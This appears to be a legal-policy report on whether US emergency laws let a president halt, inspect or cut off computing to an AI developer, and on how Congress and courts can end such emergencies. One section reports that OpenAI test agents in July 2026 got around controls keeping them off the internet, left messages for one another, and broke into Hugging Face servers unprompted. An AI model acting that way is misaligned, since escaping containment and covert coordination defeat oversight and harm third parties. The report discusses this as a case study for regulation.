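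A joint promise to delay training runs would invite the same challenge, and section 708 is the most obvious existing way around it. If three developers discovered that their newest models could hack into banks without help, they might promise, under an approved agreement, not to train any larger model until outside evaluators had tested their safeguards. A plan of action would set the size limit, the tests and an end date.

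The text of section 708 leaves room for an agreement to pause or limit AI development. An agreement must "help provide for the national defense", which the DPA defines to include protecting critical infrastructure, such as banks. The section doesn't require that an agreement increase production. But Congress wrote the DPA to strengthen American industry, and the sealift, medical and munitions programs all fit that purpose. A judge might well doubt that Congress also meant section 708 to help an industry produce less. The better reading is that the section could support a short pause tied to a specific danger, but an open-ended limit on AI progress would be hard to defend.

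The attorney general's finding would be another obstacle. Competitors could reduce many risks by sharing test results or agreeing on common security measures, which would restrict competition less than a pause. To approve a pause, the attorney general would have to explain publicly why these measures were not enough. Smaller developers would probably object that the leaders wanted to protect their lead, especially if the agreement froze everyone's models at their current size.

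Companies cannot start the process themselves, since the defense applies only to agreements that the president initiates. Trump has refused to slow AI down, so developers cannot expect an approved pause unless he changes his mind or a later president supports one. Even then, the agreement would not bind developers that stayed out, including Chinese laboratories, and section 708 does not let the government punish a participant that quits.

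Developers could use section 708 more easily to cooperate on defense. During an attack on hospitals, they could share information about the attackers' methods, divide up the work of finding weaknesses, and lend each other computing time. Like the munitions plan, this would give the government more of something it needed.

### What would expire on December 11

Most of the DPA is temporary. On September 2, 2026, Trump signed a law that funds the government through December 11 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Section 2004 of the bill moves the DPA's expiry date from September 30 to the same day, according to the text the House considered on September 1 (Congressional Record, 2026).

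As of December 3, Congress had not extended the deadline again. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another temporary funding law appeared inevitable. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported that the White House had suggested an extension to March 31, while some Democrats wanted one ending in February. Republicans lose control of both chambers on January 3, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026), and even before then most bills need some Democratic votes in the Senate.

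A new funding law would not extend the DPA unless Congress included a provision like section 2004. Congress could instead use the annual defense policy bill, which was also pending. In December 2025, it used that year's version to extend the DPA to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

The same report lists the four permanent sections by their U.S. Code numbers, while the table uses the DPA's own numbers. The table assumes that Congress does nothing before the deadline.

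| Section | Subject | After December 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Rated orders and allocation | Expires |
| 104 | Ban on wage and price controls without Congress's approval, and limits on help with chemical or biological warfare | Continues |
| 303 | Purchases and subsidies | Expires |
| 705 | Demands for information | Expires, with some doubt |
| 707 | Protection from liability for companies that obey orders | Continues |
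| 708 | Voluntary agreements | Continues |
| 721 | Review of foreign investment | Continues |

The doubt about section 705 comes from its wording, which gives the president the power while the DPA is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A president could therefore argue that the power survives the DPA's expiry. A developer would answer that the expiry clause ends section 705 too, because Congress left it off the list of exceptions. The developer's argument is probably better, but a company that received a subpoena in January would have to decide whether to risk prosecution by refusing to comply.

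Section 708 of the DPA is permanent, but the act's definition of national defense is not. If that definition expired, the president could still bring AI companies together, but the companies' lawyers might worry about relying on a term the act no longer defined.

The act most recently lapsed on September 30, 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's alert, said that federal agencies could no longer issue new rated contracts or add priority ratings to existing unrated ones. Companies still had to perform the rated contracts they already had, and agencies could arguably place new rated orders under those that allowed repeated orders. The firm cited a government audit that counted more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024.

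The lapse ended on November 12, 2025, when Trump signed a funding law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). The law extended the DPA only to January 30, 2026, according to the Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

In an AI emergency during a lapse, the president could still use models that the Pentagon had already ordered under a rated contract. A developer with no such contract could not receive a rated order until Congress acted. An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the whole Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush relied on older laws to give military orders priority. Those laws were written for the armed forces, so they would be a poor substitute if the government needed an AI model to protect hospitals.

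### Tying orders to a declared emergency

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the act to September 30, 2031, and change how presidents can use it. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on February 25, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The timing was probably a coincidence, since Congress already had to renew the act that year. The official record, U.S. Congress' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), lists two Democrats among the five sponsors, and a House committee approved the bill 41 to 0. By June it was waiting for a full House vote, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before January 3, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

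The Congressional Research Service explains that under H.R. 7688 the president could use Title I, the source of rated orders, only to address a national emergency declared by the president, a natural disaster declared under the main disaster-relief law, or a public health emergency. This would narrow the act considerably, because the president can now use Title I based on a judgment about national defense. Under the bill, the Pentagon would have needed a relevant emergency, not just a dislike of the terms of a contract, to order Anthropic to supply Claude.

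But the bill would make the presidential declaration more important. An AI attack on banks is neither a natural disaster nor, in most cases, a public health emergency, so the president would have to rely on a national emergency declaration. Since the National Emergencies Act sets no test for declaring one, the president would control both the declaration and the orders that depended on it. A president who wanted to order an AI company to act would have a new reason to declare an emergency.

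The requirement would still have some value, because the president would have to publish the declaration, tell Congress, and renew the emergency every year, none of which a rated order requires now. Its value would depend largely on how closely an order had to match the emergency. With dozens of emergencies already in force, a president might prefer to rely on an old one, even if it fit poorly, than declare a new one. The 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks could plausibly support an order to help defend banks against foreign hackers, but it would be a strange basis for an order about a dangerous model built in Texas.

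The bill would reduce the effect of a declaration on spending by removing the president's power to waive the usual notices and approvals for loans, purchases and subsidies during an emergency. It would also create a committee on emerging technology, including AI, but the committee would only study the effects of new technology and would have no say in whether an AI emergency existed.

H.R. 7688 would not require the president to declare an emergency before using section 705. The president could therefore demand a developer's test results, use them to decide whether to declare an emergency, and issue orders only afterward. This sequence is sensible, but the bill would not require it.

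## Whether the president can order an AI developer to stop

No existing law clearly allows a president to order an American company to stop training or selling an AI model, even after the company's AI agents have attacked other people's computers. The government could probably get the company's records, and it might be able to take away the chips the company was using.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

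Such an attack happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could attack software, and had given them fewer safeguards than the models it sells. An unreleased research model caused most of the trouble. Its agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet, left messages for one another, and searched other companies' systems for solutions to their test problems. From July 11, without anyone at OpenAI telling them to, they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

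Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, its staff made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company made this public on July 21. OpenAI could have known sooner, since one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs.

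The details of the incident would have made it hard for a president to intervene. The agents first left unauthorized messages during training but attacked Hugging Face during testing, so an order that halted only training would not have covered the attack. The research model had no customers, so an order to withdraw it from users would have had no effect. By the time the public learned that OpenAI was involved, the company had already begun shutting down the tests.

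### Four orders for 30 days

Suppose that agents built by a developer in Texas break into a bank and two hospital companies in the same way. The developer says it has fixed the problem and, unlike OpenAI, refuses to pause. The president declares a national emergency and wants four orders to take effect within a day and last for 30 days:

1. The developer must halt a named training run.
2. It must withdraw the model from its users.
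3. It must give government inspectors the model's weights and its logs, the records of what the agents did.
4. Its cloud company must stop supplying it with computing power.

No foreign government is involved and the country is not at war. The DPA is still in force, but whether it stays in force after December 11 depends on Congress.

### Truman and the steel mills

If the president had no statute to rely on, the case would look a lot like *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That spring the steelworkers' union called a strike for April 9 after failing to agree on a contract with the steel companies. The United States was fighting in Korea, and Truman believed a steel shortage would endanger the soldiers there. On April 8 he ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He reported this to Congress the next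 day, and Congress took no action.

The companies sued immediately. A trial judge blocked the seizure on April 30, and the Supreme Court upheld his ruling, six to three, on June 2. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the president's order needed authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and had it from neither. The national emergency Truman had proclaimed in 1950 was still in force, but it did not make the order lawful. Two statutes, including the DPA, allowed the government to seize property. The government's lawyers admitted that Truman had not met the conditions of either, and complained that the DPA's procedure was too slow for the crisis.

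Courts now rely mostly on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories by whether Congress has authorized them, stayed silent or opposed them. When Congress is silent, Jackson saw a "zone of twilight" in which the president and Congress might share authority, and he expected such cases to depend more on the pressure of events than on legal theory. When Congress is opposed, the action is valid only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

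Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already set rules for when the government could seize private property, and Truman had not followed them.

The government would argue that Congress has not addressed the Texas developer's situation, since no statute mentions stopping a training run. The developer would reply that Congress has decided several times when a president may take over or close a private business. The DPA's seizure power expired in 1953, and Congress has not restored it. The developer has the better argument against a 30-day order. But if its AI agents were breaking into hospital computer systems at the time, a judge might allow an order that lasted until the court could hear both sides.

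The Supreme Court ruled on Truman's seizure of the steel mills 55 days after it began. A 30-day AI order could expire before the Court ruled, so a trial judge's first ruling might decide in practice whether the developer had to stop.

### Closing radio stations and closing wires

IEEPA drops out quickly, because this threat comes from Texas and not from abroad.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 seems more promising because it allows a president to shut down communications facilities. The text in the U.S. Code sets different conditions for the powers over radio and wire, and a national emergency is not enough to invoke them all. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary on the section, lists these powers together as though it were enough.

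After proclaiming a national emergency or a state of "public peril or disaster", the president can suspend the federal rules that apply to radio stations, close a station and remove its equipment, or let a government department run it. To use the powers over wire communication, which includes telephone lines and fiber-optic cables, the president must proclaim that there is a war or a threat of war involving the United States. The wire powers end no later than six months after the war or the threat does.

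Congress drew this line on purpose. The president had controlled both wire and radio communications during the First World War, but that authority had lapsed. Congress restored the power over wire communications in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. A congressional committee report on the bill described it as a power for war or the threat of war.

The radio power would not help with the Texas developer, because a data center is not a radio station. Mobile phones do use radio, and FEMA's *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications* cites the section as the basis for having phone companies deliver emergency alerts. A president could in theory close cell towers in an emergency, but this would cut off everybody's phones, and people could still reach the model through a cable. A Justice Department opinion concluded that the president could control any radio station to prevent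 messages harmful to national security from leaving the country, so the president might not have to close a whole station to stop a particular message. But this opinion would be of little use against a service delivered mostly over wires.

In a war, or under a threat of one, the president would have a much stronger case. An order could disconnect a data center from the outside world, isolating the agents and cutting users off from the model, though work inside the building might continue. The cloud company would argue that a data center uses communications facilities but isn't one, a question courts have not settled. The president would also struggle to proclaim a threat of war over a dispute with a company in Texas, although an attack by a foreign government's agents would be a stronger basis for one.

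### Can a supply law forbid work?

That leaves the DPA. The main argument against using it is that Congress wrote it to get things made and delivered. Biden used the act to demand reports from AI developers. *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent*, an opinion piece in The Hill by two analysts from the conservative network Americans for Prosperity, objected that Congress meant the act to "avoid shortages during times of war and national emergency".

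This objection is much stronger against a halt order than it was against a reporting rule. When the government uses Title I to set priorities or allocate supplies, it directs goods to someone, whereas an order to stop a training run delivers nothing. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also describes the act as a way to mobilize industries and warns against treating it as a power to take them over. The developer could add that the act once contained a seizure power, which Congress let lapse.

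The best reply is in the Commerce Department's rules. Under eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, the online text of those rules, the department can direct a company to "stop or reduce production of an item", stop using certain materials, services or facilities, or divert them to another purpose. A halt order fits this wording well. The government would also point out that protecting banks and hospitals counts as national defense under the DPA, and that the president can attach conditions when allocating facilities. One condition could be that nobody uses a particular data center for the named run.

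But the rest of the rules are written for a shortage. The department may allocate only when there is too little of something to meet defense needs through priority orders, or when priority orders would severely disrupt the economy. It must first write a plan that estimates the effect on civilian customers. It must share the burden fairly among suppliers, without making any of them give up a disproportionate part of the civilian market. It may not ration anything at the retail level, and taking a chatbot away from ordinary subscribers would be roughly equivalent to retail rationing.

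An order that singles out one company for dangerous conduct fits poorly under rules for sharing out a scarce product. The department could change the rules, and in urgent circumstances the DPA lets it issue temporary ones without public comment. But the government would then have to defend a rule it had just written with one company in mind.

### The gold mines of 1942

The president would do better to give an order about the chips, as the government did with mining equipment in the Second World War. By 1942 the country was short of skilled miners and of copper and other metals. On October 8 the War Production Board, which managed the wartime economy, issued Order L-208 against gold mines, which it considered nonessential. The larger mines had to stop acquiring or using materials for new work within seven days and cease nearly all operations within 60. The board hoped the gold miners would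 go to work in copper mines but did not require it. The order lasted until June 30, 1945. Other "L" orders stopped or limited the production of cars, refrigerators and bicycles.

The DPA descends from the laws that authorized these orders. NDU Press (2025) and the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* both trace it to the War Powers Acts of the early 1940s, and the DPA's allocation clause repeats their language almost word for word. The government could argue that if "allocate" covered closing a gold mine in 1942, it covers pausing a training run now.

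The mine owners sued for compensation in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, and the judges of the Court of Claims disagreed about what the board could lawfully do. Chief Judge Jones, dissenting, sided with the government on compensation but conceded that the direct order to close the mines was invalid because no statute authorized it. He thought the board could lawfully forbid the mines to use critical materials, which would have closed them anyway. Judge Laramore, who also dissented, agreed that a president could allocate materials away from a business but could not simply shut it. In 1958 the Supreme Court took a broader view and treated the order as a lawful regulation of scarce supplies.

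Jones's distinction is a good guide to drafting an AI order. The president would find that advanced chips are scarce and that the people repairing hospital and bank networks need them. The Commerce Department would then direct the cloud company to withhold a stated number of chips from the developer's run for 30 days and offer them to the repair teams. The run would stop for lack of chips, without an order telling the developer to stop training.

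The government might not have to show that every chip went to a new user. Jones thought it impractical for an agency to assign "every bolt, nut, and piece" during a war, and the Supreme Court accepted the gold-mine order even though fewer miners than hoped had moved to copper mining.

The argument still has serious weaknesses. The Supreme Court relied on the gold-mine order's real connection to copper. In the Texas case, the president would have declared the emergency over a dangerous model, and the developer's lawyers would cite the declaration as proof that the shortage was a pretext. In 2019 the Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed "contrived." The gold-mine case also arose from a world war, and the owners were claiming money years later, whereas an AI developer would ask for an injunction on the first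 day.

Jones doubted that injunctions would help companies much in wartime, because a company that sued would appear to be hindering the war effort. A developer whose agents had just broken into two hospital companies might feel the same pressure not to sue. But *NDU Press* describes a hypothetical mobilization under the DPA that companies delay in court for months or years, partly by arguing that Congress never clearly granted so much power.

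A chip order has a fair chance of surviving in court if it is backed by a real competing need for the chips, but it would probably fail if officials could not name anyone who needed them.

### Logs, weights and inspectors

The government's strongest authority is for the third order. A subpoena under section 705 of the DPA for logs about a particular break-in would be close to the ordinary use of that power. Officials could serve it on the first day but might have to wait longer for the logs, because the Fourth Amendment generally entitles a company to ask a judge to review this kind of demand before it complies.

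Model weights are harder to inspect, because an inspector can learn very little from looking at trillions of numbers and would have to run the model. Section 705 probably allows officials to examine the weights at the developer's offices, and perhaps to watch the company's staff test the model. It is much less clear that officials could take a copy. If the developer already sells access to the model, the government could do some testing itself by placing a rated order for testing time.

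A government copy of the weights would also give spies another place to try to steal them. *The Hill* quoted John Villasenor, a technology policy scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, who warned that even the reports Biden required would amount to "a target list" for foreign hackers. The weights would be far more valuable to hackers than those reports.

The government can also seek the same evidence without declaring an emergency. Breaking into computers is a federal crime, and a judge can issue a search warrant when there is probable cause to think that a company holds evidence of one, even if the company itself is not guilty. It is uncertain whether a developer commits a crime when its agents break in without instructions, but that would not prevent a search of its logs.

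### The orders and the powers together

The table assumes a declared national emergency, no war or threat of war, and a DPA that has not lapsed. "Arguable" means that government lawyers could defend the order in good faith but might lose.

| Order | IEEPA | DPA Title I | DPA section 705 | Communications Act section 706 | Constitution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the training run | Barred: the threat is domestic | Arguable, if others need the chips | Barred: covers only information | Barred: a data center is not a radio station | Barred, except perhaps briefly during an attack |
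| Withdraw the model from users | Barred: the threat is domestic | Arguable for business customers; current rules forbid retail rationing | Barred: covers only information | Barred: closing wires requires war or its threat | Barred, except perhaps briefly during an attack |
| Hand over logs and weights | Barred: the threat is domestic | Arguable for weights and testing time; barred for logs, which are not for sale | Clear for logs; arguable for a copy of the weights | Barred: gives no power to inspect | Barred: needs a statute or a warrant |
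| Make the cloud company cut off computing | Barred: the threat is domestic | Arguable, and the strongest of the routes to a halt | Barred: covers only information | Barred: closing wires requires war or its threat | Barred, except perhaps briefly during an attack |

The order to the cloud company has a practical advantage as well as a legal one, because the company would probably comply the same day. It has less to lose than the developer, and the DPA protects it from being sued for obeying.

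### Would a halt violate free speech?

The developer would also argue that a halt order violates the First Amendment. The most detailed treatment is in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the government could restrict dangerous AI. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, because people read, teach and argue about them, but probably doesn't protect the weights, which are instructions to a machine. Their main precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which a federal appeals court protected the source code of an encryption program that an academic wanted to publish, but did not extend that holding to code that only a computer reads.

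Mark and Scher warn that if AI development counts as speech, an outright ban could be a prior restraint, an order that forbids expression before it happens. Courts almost never allow one. In 1971 the government failed to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it could not show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A rare exception came in 1979, when a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

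The halt order is easier to defend than those bans because it would stop a machine from doing something, while leaving the engineers free to publish their methods and say what they liked about the government. Since *Bernstein*, as Mark and Scher show, courts have usually upheld limits on what software does, including software that helps people make untraceable guns. The government normally has to show that such a limit serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing more break-ins at hospitals is certainly an important interest. When Mark and Scher wrote, they could say that AI had not yet demonstrated any destruction. The Hugging Face attack gives the government better evidence than it had then, though the attack was far less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb.

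Withdrawing the model from users would be harder to justify. People use chatbots to write speeches, stories and complaints about the president, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect that writing. If the danger came from agents that could operate other computers, a judge would ask why the government had not disabled only that feature. An order limited to agents would probably survive a court challenge and would address the problem more directly.

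If the developer had recently criticized the administration, its strongest free speech claim might be that the order punished it for that criticism, rather than any claim about code. Anthropic succeeded with a punishment claim in San Francisco.

### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Two cases about wartime mines suggest how this would apply to an AI developer. In 1943 the government seized a coal mine and ran it temporarily to avert a nationwide strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that this was a taking, and the owner recovered part of its losses. The gold-mine owners argued that the order against them was arbitrary, and the government estimated that losing the case could cost it $30 million to $60 million. The owners recovered nothing. The government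 had not occupied their mines or used their equipment, and the court regarded their losses as a side effect of lawful regulation.

A 30-day halt resembles the gold-mine order, so the Texas developer would probably get no compensation. A cluster of 100,000 chips that rents for $2 per chip per hour would lose $144 million in revenue over that time. If federal employees took over the data center and used it for their own work, the situation would be more like the coal-mine case, and the government would probably owe rent.

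If the government copied the weights, it would say that it had taken nothing, since the developer would still have the original. The developer would answer that the weights are valuable because nobody else has them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property and that the government can take it by disclosing it. The developer's claim would be much weaker if inspectors kept the weights confidential and deleted them after 30 days.

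Neither argument would do much to stop the order. The usual remedy for a taking is payment afterward, so the developer would need one of its other arguments to get an injunction.

### What the government could get by asking

OpenAI voluntarily did most of what a president might have ordered. It said it locked away the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had also worked with METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, to assess how the models had behaved. A White House request would probably have produced the same steps.

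A company that consents to an inspection also sets its terms. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to July 13. That period included the attack on Hugging Face but not the warning signs in May and June or the following days up to July 19, when agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems. Government inspectors with a subpoena would not have to accept such a limit.

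Federal agencies could do better by negotiating terms in advance. Their contracts could require developers to report any break-in within a day and give the government access to the logs, and could require agencies to stop using the model until someone finds the cause. A developer that broke these terms could be excluded from federal contracts, which would worry most large companies. But a developer that cares more about finishing its next model than about selling to the government might accept the loss and keep training.

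Officials can also make compulsion look likely without using it. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker's observation that potential authority is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". The uncertain entries in the table would be useful for this, because a developer's lawyers could not promise their client a win. However, the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

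The cloud company may be the easiest to persuade. Cloud providers generally forbid customers to use their computers for hacking, so a provider that learned of the break-ins could suspend the developer under its own terms, without a statute or an emergency declaration, within an hour of a phone call. But the largest developers have started to build their own data centers, and if the training run were in one of those, there would be no separate cloud company to ask.

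## How Congress and the courts can end or block an AI emergency

If the president signs the four orders against the Texas developer, Congress can vote to end the emergency and the developer can ask a court to block the orders, but both would struggle to finish within 30 days. Even if Congress ended the emergency, that would not end an order under Title I of the DPA, because Title I doesn't depend on an emergency.

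### The expedited timetable

Apart from lapsing on its anniversary, an emergency ends if the president proclaims it over or if Congress enacts a joint resolution terminating it, under the U.S. Code's *National emergencies*. Any member of either chamber can introduce a termination resolution, and the NEA gives it a fast track:

1. A committee has 15 calendar days to send the resolution to the floor.
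2. The chamber votes within three more days. A simple majority is enough, and senators cannot filibuster.
3. The other chamber does the same, with another 15 days and another three.
4. If the two chambers pass different texts, a joint committee has six days to reconcile them, and both chambers have six days to vote on the result.
5. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the resolution.
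6. After a veto, two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber can enact it anyway. The NEA sets no deadline for this vote.

If both chambers used all the time in the first three steps, the resolution would reach the president after 36 days, when a 30-day halt order would already have expired. Congress can move faster, as it did in 2019, when the House passed a resolution against Trump's border emergency four days after Representative Joaquin Castro introduced it and the Senate passed it 16 days later. Trump vetoed it the next day. Even so, the vote to override him, which failed, came 32 days after Castro introduced the resolution.

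The majority can also block the fast track, because each chamber can change its own rules. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes how a Democratic House suspended the procedure in 2021 to prevent votes on ending the COVID-19 emergency. A Republican House did much the same in March 2025 for the drug-trafficking emergencies behind Trump's first tariffs. Under its rule, the remaining days of the session did not count as "calendar days", so the committee's 15 days never ran out.

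### The duty to consider a vote

Every six months that an emergency continues, the U.S. Code requires each chamber of Congress to "meet to consider a vote" on ending it. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies. With 51 emergencies in force, each chamber would now have to consider about 100 such votes a year.

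Congress has almost never met to consider ending a national emergency. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee met twice in 1980 to review Jimmy Carter's Iran emergency and decided both times that no resolution was warranted. Its chairman, Frank Church, had led the inquiry that produced the National Emergencies Act (NEA). The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting before 2005, when a member introduced a resolution on the Hurricane Katrina emergency. Congress interprets the NEA as allowing it to vote on ending an emergency without requiring it to do so.

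If Congress ignores its duty to meet and consider an emergency, there is no legal consequence. In *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987), companies challenging the embargo on Nicaragua argued that the emergency had lapsed because Congress never met to consider it, but the First Circuit disagreed. A 2023 bill would have required an actual vote every six months, according to Legilist's *HR 868*, but the House never passed it.

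The six-month periods also limit opponents of an emergency, because the Senate seems to allow only one fast-track vote per emergency in each period, counting from the declaration. If the president declared an AI emergency on March 1, 2027, and senators voted on it that month, they might have to wait until September for another fast-track vote. Members who expected damaging evidence in May would have a reason to delay the first vote.

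### What *Chadha* took away

The original NEA gave Congress much more power to end an emergency. Majorities in both chambers could do so by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president.

The Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) left Congress unable to end an emergency by concurrent resolution. An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha to remain in the United States after he overstayed his student visa, but the House canceled that decision under a law that let either chamber do so alone. The Court held that a vote that changes people's legal rights is an act of legislation, which the Constitution requires to pass both chambers and then go to the president. A concurrent resolution does not meet that requirement because it never goes to the president.

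In 1985 Congress amended the NEA so that ending an emergency takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto, rather than a concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, argued that Congress and the president would reach the same impasse with either kind of resolution. But if every member votes, ending an emergency that the president wants to keep now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto, compared with 218 and 51 under the 1976 text.

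Congress can still pass a concurrent resolution, but a president can ignore it. In June 2026 both chambers passed one directing Trump to end military action against Iran, and the White House called it unconstitutional. Scott Anderson of the Brookings Institution doubted that anyone would have standing to enforce it, according to Zengerle's *U.S. Senate votes to halt Iran war in latest rebuke of Trump*.

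### The votes since 2019

Both chambers voted twice in 2019 to end the border emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The Senate held a series of narrow votes on the tariff emergencies of 2025 (Michigan Public, *4 GOP senators join Democrats to rebuke Trump on tariffs*, 2025; Office of Senator Tim Kaine, *US Senate passes bill to terminate Trump tariffs against Brazil*; Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Kaine, Paul, Klobuchar & Schumer Legislation Challenging Trump’s Tariffs on Canada*, 2025).

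| Emergency | Vote to end it | Attempt to override the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Border, first resolution | House 245–182 (February 26, 2019); Senate 59–41 (March 14) | House 248–181; needed 286 |
| Border, second resolution | Senate 54–41 (September 25, 2019); House 236–174 (September 27) | Senate 53–36; needed 60 |
| Tariffs on Canada | Senate 51–48 (April 2025) and 50–46 (October 29); House 219–211 (February 11, 2026) | None |
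| Tariffs on most countries | Senate 49–49, failed (April 2025); Senate 51–47 (October 30) | None |
| Tariffs on Brazil | Senate 52–48 (October 28, 2025) | None |

The House voted on ending the Canada emergency only after its rule blocking such votes expired. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* recounts that Speaker Mike Johnson tried to extend the rule until August, but three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat him. Both chambers had then voted to end the emergency, but on different resolutions. Nine days after the House vote, the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs, giving importers relief that Congress had not.

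Congress has ended one emergency by resolution, the COVID-19 emergency. In early 2023 the House voted 229–197 and the Senate 68–23 to end it, and Biden signed the measure on April 10. Because he chose not to veto it, the case is little evidence of whether Congress could end an emergency that a president was determined to keep.

### The Congress that meets on January 3, 2027

Democrats won a much larger House majority in November 2026 than they had in 2019. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats and Republicans at least 173, with three undecided. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44.

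The House total is not yet final. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) gave December 8 as the date for certifying a recount in Minnesota, and Louisiana holds two runoffs on December 12. These seats could change the arithmetic only slightly:

| | Democratic seats | Needed to pass | Needed to override a veto | Republicans needed for an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 259 to 262 | 218 | 290 | 28 to 31 |
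| Senate | 56 | 51 | 67 | 11 |

Democrats could therefore send Trump a resolution ending an AI emergency without any Republican votes, and no Republican speaker could keep it off the floor. They would need Republican votes to override his veto.

The Senate figure looks attainable because 12 Republican senators voted to end the border emergency in March 2019, though there were 53 Republicans in the Senate then. Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Mitch McConnell and Rand Paul were the Republicans who voted against the Canada tariffs. Collins lost her seat and McConnell is retiring, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

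The House is the greater obstacle. Only 14 House Republicans voted to override Trump's veto in 2019, and six voted to end the Canada emergency. Members also become more cautious after a veto. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that in January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's vetoes of two domestic bills that had originally passed with more than two-thirds support.

An AI emergency might divide the parties differently. Some Republicans dislike federal control of business, and some Democrats want stricter limits on AI companies. A halt order against a developer whose agents had attacked hospitals could attract support from both parties, and Democrats might not want to end the emergency.

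### Money, expiry dates and amendments

Congress can also refuse to fund an emergency. A funding bill could bar the Commerce Department from spending money to enforce a particular order, and officials who defied the ban could face criminal penalties. The president can veto a funding bill too, but the government may then run out of money, so the bill gives Congress more bargaining power than a termination resolution does. Senators can filibuster the bill, however, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes.

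The border emergency shows why a ban on spending would have to be worded broadly. In February 2019, Congress gave Trump $1.375 billion for border barriers, far less than he wanted. He signed the bill and declared the emergency the same day so he could use military construction money. A spending ban is also less effective against an order to a private company than against a wall, because sending a cloud provider a letter ordering it to withhold chips costs the government almost nothing.

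Congress can act without the president's signature only by letting the DPA expire. If either chamber refused to renew the act, the president would lose Title I authority and would have no bill to veto. The Pentagon would also lose its power to issue new rated orders for munitions, so this would be a blunt way to stop a single AI order. A majority would do better to offer a renewal with conditions, such as an explicit ban on using Title I to halt AI development or, if members preferred, clear authority to do so for a limited time.

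Congress could also amend the NEA or IEEPA. In 2019 Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, proposed that new emergencies end after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve them. Supporters would then need a majority in both chambers to extend an emergency, whereas opponents now need two-thirds of both to end one over a veto. The change would not prevent a halt order that lasted only 30 days.

A stand-alone amendment would face the usual veto, so its supporters would probably attach it to the annual defense policy bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). The override passed 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate, with votes from Republicans who would not defy Trump over an emergency but were willing to do so over military pay and weapons.

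### What judges will and will not decide

No court appears to have overturned a declaration under the NEA on the ground that no emergency existed. When environmental groups challenged the border emergency, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in 2020 that he could not decide whether the situation was an emergency, because the act contains no standard for a judge to apply. A developer that argued its model was not dangerous enough to justify a declaration would probably lose for the same reason.

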